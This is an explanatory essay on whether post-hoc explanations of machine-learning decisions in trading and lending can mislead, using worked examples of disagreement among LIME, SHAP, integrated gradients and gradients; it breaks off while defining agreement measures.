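# Whether post-hoc explanations of AI decisions can mislead: disagreeing methods, changing market conditions and over-reading a single rationale

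## What a post-hoc explanation is and how it can mislead

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's decision that a separate method, called an explainer, produces afterwards. It is usually a short list of the inputs that mattered most. Traders, lenders and their supervisors use these lists because many of the models they work with are too complicated to read directly.

Suppose a trading model outputs "sell" for a share. One explainer ranks 30-day momentum (how far the price has risen or fallen over the past month) as the most important factor. Another explainer, run on the same decision, ranks volatility (how widely the price has been swinging) first. The trader sees only the momentum list. She concludes that the model reacted to the fall in price, and she expects the sell signal to lift once the price steadies. If the model was reacting mainly to volatility, the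 signal may well stay. She can't tell this from her list, because it looks the same whether or not another method would agree with it.

The case is invented, but its elements are common in real research. *Overreaction as an indicator for momentum in algorithmic trading* (2026) uses SHAP, one of the two most common explainers, to explain the signals of models that trade Apple shares, and volatility is among the features it examines. Momentum often ranks highest too. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) cites an analysis of 166 stock characteristics in which momentum and trading features contributed heavily.

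### Models, features and attributions

Here, a model is a rule learned from past data that turns inputs into an output, such as a credit score or the probability that a price will fall. Each input, such as a momentum indicator or a borrower's income, is called a feature. An attribution is the number an explainer assigns to one feature for its contribution to one output. The number is usually positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The features with the largest attributions are called the drivers.

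Some models need no separate explanation. A lender that adds up points for income, debts and missed payments can print the whole scorecard, and an applicant can redo the sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For a large neural network, or for hundreds of decision trees voting together, they use a simpler "explanation model" that approximates the original. Post-hoc explanations rely on this approximation, which causes much of the trouble with them.

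Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that designers should build readable models for such decisions from the start. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and argue that any post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because a model that an explanation matched completely would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining. This argument seems hasty, since an explanation can be accurate about one decision, or accurate enough for a given purpose, without reproducing the whole model. Rudin's advice also has a practical limit, which she accepts as a co-author of Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026). *Position* says that readable models are preferable where feasible, but that many modern models have no known readable version and post-hoc methods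 are often the only tools available.

### What goes into an explainer and what comes out

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains one decision at a time and requires being able to run the model as often as needed. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. This produces a short list of features with weights, some for the decision and some against. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu; sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The list describes how the model behaves only for cases similar to that patient's. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even among those cases, no faithful list of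 this kind may exist.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, takes the decision, the model and a reference, typically a set of past data. It starts from the model's average output, as if nothing were known about the case, then adds the features one at a time and records how the output changes. Since the order can matter, it averages over the possible orders. Each feature gets one attribution, and the attributions add up to the difference between the average output and the actual one. SHAP therefore explains why this decision differs from the reference, and using a different reference changes what it explains.

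Two further explainers rely on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. Saliency takes the network and one case, and returns that sensitivity for every feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used it on image classifiers to find the pixels that need to change least to move the score most. Saliency can miss a feature that drove the score. If a "sell" score rises with volatility up to a ceiling and then stays flat, a small change on a very volatile day has no effect, so saliency gives volatility a zero even though volatility raised the score to the ceiling. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to avoid this. The method also takes a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing here", and adds up the sensitivities along a straight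 line from the baseline to the case. It returns one attribution per feature, and these sum to the difference between the outputs for the case and the baseline. The paper suggests a black picture as the baseline for images, but a share price has no equally obvious neutral state.

A surrogate decision tree approximates the whole model instead of explaining one decision. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) generate new cases that resemble existing data, label them with the model's outputs, and fit a tree of yes-or-no questions to the labels. The result is a flow chart that a person can follow. The tree's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the model's outputs on fresh cases.

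A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have turned a decision into a preferred outcome, without attributing the decision to particular inputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. Several such statements can be true of one refusal, since different changes might each have led to approval. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering a varied set, because a person can't always make the smallest change.

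### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computes, and its plausibility is how convincing it is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate the two and argue that confusing them is dangerous. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation she takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since she acts on it with legal consequences.

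They also show why better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful. In their made-up system, the explanation highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions with it because the meaningful words appear with correct answers, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output.

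An explanation can also seem implausible yet accurately describe what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. LIME's list for one post included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These are absurd reasons for calling a text atheist, but they were useful because they revealed that the model was relying on message headers. Editing the list to make it seem more sensible would have hidden that fault.

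An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when it should, such as on a second run or for a nearly identical case. It can be stable without being faithful, and the reverse. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work on methods whose output stays the same even after researchers randomize the model's weights, which wipes out whatever the model had learned. Such output is stable but carries no information about the model. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees that reproduced a diabetes-risk model better than older kinds of extracted tree at every size they tried. But when they extracted ten trees from that model, two trees on average agreed on only 52% of their corresponding branching points, and on 67% with ten times as many samples. Trees that match the model's outputs about equally well can therefore show a reader different questions.

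Faithfulness is the hardest of the three properties to check. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can't judge it by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as erasing the features that the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the output may change because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2025) instead scores four bond-default models by how closely LIME's and SHAP's feature contributions correlate. Such agreement is reassuring, but both explainers can make the same mistake. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results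 can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use, which is probably the only standard that any of these methods could meet.

### Three ways an explanation misleads

An explanation can be wrong about the model, which in the trader's case would mean that momentum hardly affected the output. Explanations may also be less accurate for some cases than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measures how accurately readable stand-in models reproduce a black box for different groups of people, and finds that a group's accuracy can differ from the average by 0 to 13.5%. Gaps remained even when the black box was trained on equal numbers of cases from each group. A lender could therefore report good average accuracy while giving one group of applicants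 noticeably worse explanations. LIME also explains through a stand-in, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) recommends checking how well it mimics the model near the case being explained.

An explanation can also mislead when it correctly answers one question but its reader takes it as the answer to another. Suppose momentum separates today from an average day, but a change in volatility would return the output to "hold". A list headed by momentum and a list headed by volatility would both be correct, but a trader who wants to know when the signal will change needs the second. Similarly, in the loan example, an income of £45,000 was one way to get the loan approved, but it doesn't follow that income weighed most in the refusal. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, find this confusion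 where engineers hand explanations to decision-makers. The engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale, but the decision-makers want to know what would happen if they intervened, which the ranking doesn't show.

Finally, an explanation can be right about the model while its reader mistakes it for a fact about the market or the person. Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that a counterfactual describes only what the model "believes", which may be false. If someone trusts a stranger for being a Capricorn, the star sign correctly explains the trust but isn't evidence that the stranger is trustworthy. The mistake is easier to make with markets, because descriptions of the model's behaviour sound like economics. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) uses Shapley values, the quantity behind SHAP, to explain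 a network that forecasts returns and trading volume. For Apple shares, past gains tended to lower the return forecast, and the paper cautiously treats such patterns as preliminary evidence that the network has learned stable structure. A reader who shortens this to "Apple shares fall back after a rise" has turned a finding about the network into a claim about the market without testing it.

A feature can have a large attribution in a model that would do just as well without it, so testing whether the feature improves the model requires a separate step. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) forecasts volatility partly from news and computes SHAP values for its fitted models, but it uses the values only to measure how far each input moves the forecast. It compares forecast errors to test whether news text improves the forecasts.

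### Why people in finance want explanations anyway

People want explanations for different reasons. Developers want to find faults, such as a feature that leaks the answer into the training data. Supervisors and risk managers want grounds for letting a model run or stopping it. Paterakis and colleagues note that staff who receive a fraud alert need more than a yes or no, including the factors behind the alert and how confident the prediction is. For customers, Wachter and colleagues list three aims: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change for a better result next time. In practice, developers may come first. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey in which organizations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting.

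There is decent evidence that imperfect explanations help with troubleshooting. Ribeiro and colleagues compared their newsgroup classifier with a version trained on cleaned-up posts. The original scored higher on held-out posts, 94.0% against 88.6%, but lower on web pages collected separately, 57.3% against 69.0%. Anyone choosing by accuracy on held-out posts would have picked the worse model. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, were good at picking the better one after seeing explanations from both.

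In another test, the same researchers deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it after seeing only its predictions, and 3 did after also seeing explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The test was small, the students had taken a machine-learning course, and anyone could recognize the flaw once it was pointed out. Far fewer people could say as confidently that a model is wrong to use momentum to predict a fall in a share's price.

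Practitioners are mostly positive about post-hoc explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners across fields, not only in finance, and 44.1% said that explanations had helped significantly and 32.4% moderately. The survey's organizers acknowledge that it may have attracted people who already liked the tools, and 23.5% of respondents either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want the field to stop trying to explain black boxes, accept that the tools are useful for debugging. A developer can tolerate many wrong explanations because she can test each one by removing the suspect feature, retraining the model and checking the result. A trader with one list on her screen, or an applicant with one reason in a letter, usually can't run that check.

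## Why two methods name different drivers for the same decision

Two explainers can name different drivers for one decision even when both work as designed, because they calculate different quantities. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. A model small enough to work out by hand shows where it comes from. Call momentum $a$ and volatility $b$, and let the model's score be

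$$f(a,b)=a\,b^2.$$

That day $a=2$ and $b=1$, so the score is 2. The units are invented and no trading firm would use such a model, but anyone can see exactly how the score depends on each input. The standard explainers still give different answers about which input mattered more.

### Four formulas for the same score

The gradient, which saliency reports, lists how fast the score changes with each input at the case itself:

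$$\nabla f(x)=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1},\dots,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}\right).$$

Here the rate for momentum is $b^2$, which is 1, and the rate for volatility is $2ab$, which is 4, so volatility ranks first. This ranking depends on the units. If the firm recorded volatility in units a tenth of the size, the same day's figure would be 10 and its rate would drop to 0.4. Momentum would then rank first, although every day's score would be unchanged.

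Integrated gradients don't have this problem with units, but they need a reference $x'$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write the attribution to feature $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Each input's share is the score's average rate of change with respect to that input, along the straight line from the reference to the case, multiplied by the amount the input changed. The points on the line from the reference (0,0) are $(2\alpha,\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1. The rate for momentum is $\alpha^2$, which averages 1/3, and momentum changes by 2, so its share is 2/3. The rate for volatility is $4\alpha^2$, which averages 4/3, and volatility changes by 1, so its share is 4/3. The shares add up to 2, the whole difference between the scores. Volatility's share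 is twice as large because the model squares volatility.

SHAP rests on the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a joint gain among players. The players here are the features, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in the set $S$ are known:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Suppose an unknown feature takes its reference value, again 0. If momentum comes first, the inputs become (2,0) and the score stays at 0. Adding volatility then raises the score to 2, so volatility gets all the credit. In the other order, momentum gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 1, so they tie.

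Sundararajan and Najmi explain the difference using a box with the reference at one corner and the case at the opposite corner. Integrated gradients follow the diagonal, while the Shapley calculation follows the edges, switching one feature at a time. If the Shapley calculation instead splits each feature's change into many tiny steps, its results for a smooth model approach those of integrated gradients. In their example, the cube of $x_1+x_2$ at (5,1), integrated gradients from zero give 180 and 36, and Shapley values give 170 and 46. They consider the integrated gradients result "a bit more principled" because it keeps the inputs' ratio of five to one. But integrated gradients need a model with gradients, which rules out collections of decision trees.

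In the formula for LIME from Ribeiro and colleagues, $g$ is the simple model, $z$ is an altered copy of the case, and $z'$ is the copy's description in simplified features, such as whether each original feature is on or off:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

$D$ is the distance between the copy and the case, $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated explanations, for instance by capping the number of features. If switching a feature off means setting it to 0, there are four possible copies, which the small model scores 0, 0, 0 and 2. With equal weights, the best-fitting linear model gives momentum and volatility a coefficient of 1 each. A narrower neighbourhood raises both coefficients towards 2. If distance counts the features switched off,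 the two coefficients stay equal at any width.

| Calculation | Momentum | Volatility | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 4 | How fast does the score move if one input changes slightly? |
| Integrated gradients from (0,0) | 2/3 | 4/3 | How much of the rise comes through each input if both move together? |
| Shapley values from (0,0) | 1 | 1 | How much does switching on each input add, averaged over the orders? |
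| LIME with on-off copies, equal weights | 1 | 1 | Which weighted sum best imitates the score over the altered copies? |

### Changing the reference

If the reference changes from (0,0) to (0,1), a day with no momentum but the same volatility as today, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give momentum 2 and volatility 0. A trader who used integrated gradients would see the leading driver switch from volatility to momentum, although the model and the decision are the same. With (2,0) as the reference, both methods give all the credit to volatility.

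An input that equals its reference value can't receive any credit. Integrated gradients multiplies the input's average gradient by its distance from the reference, which is zero, and the Shapley calculation replaces the input's value with the same value. Zero credit for volatility therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores it, since the score would fall to zero if volatility did. The two methods agree perfectly when the reference is (0,1), but a reader would be wrong to take their agreement as proof that volatility doesn't matter.

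None of these references is wrong. The first is used to explain why today's score is higher than in a dead market, and the second why it is higher than on a flat day that was just as jumpy. Sundararajan and Najmi see this flexibility as useful. For a refused loan, they suggest a reference that matches the applicant on whatever she can't change, such as her age, so that only things she can change get credit. That seems sensible for advice, but it also means that whoever picks the reference decides whether age can appear on the list, which matters a great deal if the applicant suspects age discrimination.

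SHAP usually uses a set of past data as its reference, which amounts to averaging over many single references. If half of the past days were (0,1) and half were (2,0), the Shapley values would be 1 each, although neither kind of day would give a tie on its own. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make the related point that the average score may be one that no real case has, so an explanation of why a case differs from it may compare the case with something that nobody expected. Taking the past data from a different market period changes the comparison again.

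Evidence from outside finance suggests that the choice of reference matters with real models too. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of models that detect floods in radar images, notes that the reference can strongly shape an explanation. It also describes an earlier experiment in which researchers hid parts of a picture behind a grey square, and the areas the explanation highlighted shifted with the size of the square. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ran integrated gradients from two references, one with every feature at its average and one with every feature at its minimum. The minimum generally worked better for predicting the model's behaviour, but both were often close to guessing, and the researchers saw no way to know in advance which reference would suit a given task.

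### When two features move together

Correlated features also cause methods to disagree, which matters in finance because many indicators come from the same prices. Suppose the model is $f=x_1$ and the data contain a second feature, $x_2$, that always equals $x_1$. Both features are 1 today and average 0. The model never uses $x_2$, but methods disagree about how much credit it should get.

The Shapley values depend on how the explainer fills in a feature it treats as unknown. The interventional version draws the unknown feature from past data without regard to the known one, which breaks the correlation. Knowing $x_2$ then gives no information about $x_1$, so the expected score stays at 0 until $x_1$ is known, and the Shapley values are (1, 0). The conditional version fills in the unknown feature with values that fit the known one. Once $x_2$ is known to be 1, $x_1$ must be 1 as well, so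 whichever feature is revealed first raises the expected score from 0 to 1, and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

Kumar and colleagues set out both sides. Adler and colleagues, whom they cite, hold that a feature's influence includes any information about it that reaches the model through other features. Counting this information helps expose proxies, as in redlining, where a lender uses an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output when changed by itself, and Sundararajan and Najmi share that worry. Even when a model doesn't use a legally forbidden feature, a conditional explanation may give that feature a large attribution and wrongly suggest that the model uses it.

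They also showed the effect on real data, using a linear model trained to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features. The model used only three of them: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional method still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven, while Shapley values from a fixed reference were zero for those seven.

Which result is more useful probably depends on the question. A developer who wants to know which columns the model uses needs (1, 0). A supervisor who wants to know whether forbidden information might be entering through a permitted column will find (0.5, 0.5) more useful, although that result can't show that anyone intended the proxy or that the model would do worse without it.

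Each version also has its own problems. The conditional one requires estimating how every combination of features relates to every other, and real data rarely contain enough cases. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when each of a case's values occurs nowhere else in the data, all features get equal credit, whatever the model does. Smoothing the data by treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the attributions then depend on the amount of smoothing, and Sundararajan and Najmi see no clear rule for choosing it.

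Duplicate columns can also change an explanation. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding an exact copy of one feature changes the conditional Shapley values of all the features, even if the model's behaviour on real cases stays the same. Their argument also applies to the momentum model. If we add an identical second volatility column, and count volatility as known once either column is known, there are six orderings. Momentum completes the pair in four of them and gets 4/3, while each volatility column does so in one and gets 1/3. Momentum and volatility were tied at 1 before the copy, but now momentum leads 4/3 to 2/3, even with the two volatility values added together. Adding or removing a duplicate column could therefore change which feature is named as the main driver without changing the model's scores.

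The interventional version creates combinations of feature values that can't occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the first two. Changing only the third produces inputs unlike any in the training data. The model's outputs for these inputs may be arbitrary, but they still count towards the explanation. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that SHAP's explanations make them look fair.

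A reader can't tell from the name SHAP which version was used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, but KernelSHAP, their method for any kind of model, assumes that features are independent and so in effect computes the interventional version. TreeSHAP, a faster method for decision trees, comes in both versions. Sundararajan and Najmi had to email Lundberg to find out what its original version assumed about the data. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for groups of cases where explanations agree, shows that dependence between features can by itself make explanations disagree, even about a feature that has a linear effect in the model and doesn't interact with any other.

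### LIME's neighbourhood and its samples

LIME has no single reference in the same sense, but someone must decide how far the altered copies may lie from the case and how much the distant ones count. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default version for tables, which first splits each feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make an altered copy, LIME picks a random bin for every feature and draws a value from it. It then records only whether each feature landed in the same bin as in the real case. The linear model learns from these yes-or-no records, with closer copies counting for more.

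LIME's number for momentum describes the effect of being in today's momentum bin, not the effect of slightly more momentum. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the explanation depends only on which bins the case falls into, so it stays the same while the case moves within its bins and can change completely when the case crosses a boundary. They also show that for linear models, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's own, and features that the model doesn't use get a weight of zero apart from sampling noise. For models that divide the cases into boxes, such as decision trees, they found artefacts that could mislead.

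The neighbourhood's width is harder to set. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) show that if the neighbourhood is very wide, LIME fits one straight line to the whole model, which fails for a complicated model. They also show that if it is very narrow, nearly every copy that counts lies in the same bins as the case, so LIME misses the relevant features because there is nothing to compare. Some widths in between can make an important feature disappear from the explanation. Even a well-chosen width generally leaves some error, because the simplified features can't reproduce the model exactly.

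LIME also works from a random sample of copies, so two runs can differ. Garreau and von Luxburg prove for linear models that this sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes about four times as many. More copies make LIME's answer for a given width more consistent, but they don't correct a badly chosen width.

A variant of LIME called C-LIME shows how neighbourhood width affects the weights in the momentum model. Instead of using bins, it draws the copies from a normal distribution centred on the case, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Fitting a straight line with an intercept to $a\,b^2$ around (2,1) gives a weight of $1+\sigma^2$ for momentum and 4 for volatility. In a tiny neighbourhood, these match the gradient's weights of 1 and 4. At $\sigma=1$ they are 2 and 4, and at $\sigma=2$ they are 5 and 4. Momentum's weight grows because wider neighbourhoods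 include days with much higher volatility, when momentum has more effect on the output. It exceeds volatility's weight once $\sigma$ passes $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73.

### Proofs that one method is the right one

Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP with a proof that only one solution in its class has a certain set of desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the proof shows how to divide the credit once $v(S)$, the score with only some features known, is fixed, but not how to fill in the unknown features. Each way of filling them in leads to its own "unique" Shapley value, and the results can differ greatly. Disagreement with SHAP therefore doesn't necessarily mean that another method is wrong.

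Shapley values computed from a fixed reference have been proved to be the only method that meets a certain set of conditions, some of which concern the model itself. One condition is that if a model's output never falls when a feature rises, that feature's attribution should rise only if its value rises. If this is replaced with a different condition, the only method that qualifies is integrated gradients. The replacement condition is that if a model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the reference is zero, attributions should be proportional to the inputs. Both conditions sound reasonable, and most people who read an explanation would have no opinion about which to prefer.

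Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later researchers found counterexamples to Sundararajan and colleagues' claims that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying certain conditions. The paper offers four replacement proofs, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method within a class that meets a different set of conditions. These proofs give the method stronger support, but people can still reject the conditions.

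Kumar and colleagues question additivity, the Shapley condition that the attributions for the sum of two games must equal the sum of the attributions for each game. This condition suits models that add up their inputs, but they argue that it is uninformative for models that multiply them. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, Shapley values split the output equally whatever the features' sizes. With two such features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

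There may be no single correct attribution. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares two accounts of the true explanation for a trivially simple text model. Shapley values give each feature's average importance over a neighbourhood of the case, while a minimal sufficient subset identifies the features the model uses on that case in isolation. The thesis treats both as equally valid. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exactly computed Shapley values can give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and none to one that is relevant, and concludes that they should be expected to mislead decision-makers. That conclusion is fair if a decision-maker wants to know which features were relevant, but it matters less if she wants the score divided among the features and knows that Shapley values do this.

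### No method is best everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight explanation methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients and integrated gradients, all approximate the model near the case with a linear one. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use, called the neighbourhood, and in how they score the fit. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off and fit the linear model to the original model's outputs, while integrated gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero and fits to the original model's rates of change.

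Two methods can name different leading drivers even for a linear model. Suppose a score is $3a+b$, with $a=1$ and $b=10$. Gradients give the weights, 3 and 1, so $a$ leads. When they compare the inputs with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients give each weight multiplied by its input, 3 and 10, so $b$ leads. Han and colleagues confirmed this pattern with a linear model of life expectancy, and got similar results with a logistic model that predicts whether home-equity borrowers will fall behind on payments.

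Their "no free lunch" theorem extends this argument. Let $d(f,\mathcal G)$ be the error that remains when the best available simple model imitates $f$ over its whole range. For any explanation that fits $f$ closely in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$. If $f$ is itself simple enough, $d$ is zero and the bound is trivial. Otherwise, the question of which explanation is best has no answer until a neighbourhood is specified.

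However, the theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists. The proof finds an input that the explanation handles badly and builds a neighbourhood containing it, but that input may be far from any market day or borrower that anyone cares about. The paper's experiment is more worrying in practice. For 100 cases, Han and colleagues altered the features that each explainer ranked as important or unimportant and measured how much the output changed. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did best, but when they added small random noise instead, gradients did best. Someone selling an explainer could therefore choose a test on which it is likely to do well.

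Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result about the case itself. They imagine a person who sees an attribution and has to decide between two claims about the model near that case, for example that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Specificity is her worst-case chance of keeping the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is her worst-case chance of switching to the second when that is true. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. For any rule that uses only the attribution, they prove that

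$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference from the reference, and linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both.

Suppose a model has one feature, momentum, which is 1 today and 0 at the reference. Because the method is complete, momentum must get the whole difference between the two scores, whatever happens in between. In model A, the score rises steadily from 0 to 2. In model B, it rises from 0 to 3 at the halfway point and then falls, passing 2 at today's value. Momentum gets an attribution of 2 in both models, yet a little more momentum raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B. The general proof assumes only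 that some reference data lie outside the neighbourhood in question and that the models under consideration are flexible enough for their scores to bend in between, as neural networks of moderate size usually are.

This is arguably a worst case. Training doesn't select models for having misleading explanations, and a lender may know more about its model than the attribution shows. If the lender forces its score to rise with income, model B is impossible, but then the lender doesn't need SHAP to find out whether income helps. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses a different analysis to reach a similar conclusion. It finds that nobody can deduce anything tangible about a model from an explanation of one decision without an assurance that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable near the case.

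Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case. For a simple family of one-feature models, they calculated that the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time, which is poor but better than guessing. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 cases per network, they raised and lowered features by up to 10% of their range and tested whether attributions could have predicted the model's response. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably, and no method did well on images. The networks for tabular data were small and none used market data, so the exact results may not apply to trading, but they suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

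Correlation can also make attributions fail in simpler settings. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for methods that credit groups of features instead of single ones. In the momentum model, such a method would report that momentum and volatility together produced the score of 2. This may be more accurate than splitting the credit between them, because any score above zero requires both.

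### Whether the disagreement is harmless

If two methods measure different things, their results may differ without conflicting, like a room's height and width. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes roughly this position. It says agreement between saliency and KernelSHAP would be strange, since they compute different quantities, and it proposes checks to make before reporting a disagreement. Both methods should explain the same output at the same level of detail, use the same reference and treat unknown features in the same way. Each result should also be compared with a longer, more exact run to rule out approximation error. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after all these checks.

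These checks would resolve every disagreement in the table above. That is a good defence of the methods, but it helps a reader only if she knows which question each list answers. The trader with the "sell" signal wants to know what would make the signal go away, but her screen doesn't show the reference or the formula.

A Shapley value can correctly explain a person's score without showing her how to raise it. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model scores people as $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone with $x=1$ gets 2, the highest possible score, and a Shapley value of 2. This value correctly explains why she scored above the average of 0, but if she takes the positive number as advice to raise $x$ further, her score will fall.

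Researchers make this kind of mistake too. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that used Shapley values to judge the eligibility rules for cancer trials. It concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect on the survival measure. That conclusion doesn't follow from the values alone, because a complete and linear method can give a feature zero even when the output is sensitive to it. Unlike most traders or borrowers, those researchers had chosen the method themselves.

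Labelling each list with its reference and the question it answers would prevent some of these mistakes, but the list still wouldn't answer questions the method never addressed. For questions about what would happen if an input changed, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and rerunning the model. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model is sensitive to ten features, raising no false alarms and catching over 90% of real sensitivities, provided its output can't change too abruptly. For the momentum model, we can learn a lot from two runs. Halving momentum lowers the score from 2 to 1, and halving volatility lowers it to 0.5.

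## How often methods disagree, and how practitioners choose between them

Real models have far more inputs than the momentum model, so nobody can work out their explanations by hand, and researchers have to measure how often explainers disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) began with interviews of 25 data scientists who used explainers in their daily work at three American technology and financial services companies. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. These shares are probably higher than among data scientists in general, because the researchers recruited through the companies' explainability groups and mailing lists.

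### Six measures of agreement

The interviewees paid little attention to the sizes of the attributions. All but one said that the numbers from different explainers weren't comparable, since LIME returns the weights of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of an output. They looked at which features ranked highest, usually the top five to ten, and at their order and signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Sixteen also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

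Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Let $T_k(A)$ be the $k$ features with the largest attributions in explanation $A$, ignoring signs, and let $r_A(i)$ and $s_A(i)$ be the rank and sign of feature $i$. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists:

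$$\text{rank agreement}=\frac{|\{i\in T_k(A)\cap T_k(B):\ r_A(i)=r_B(i)\}|}{k}.$$

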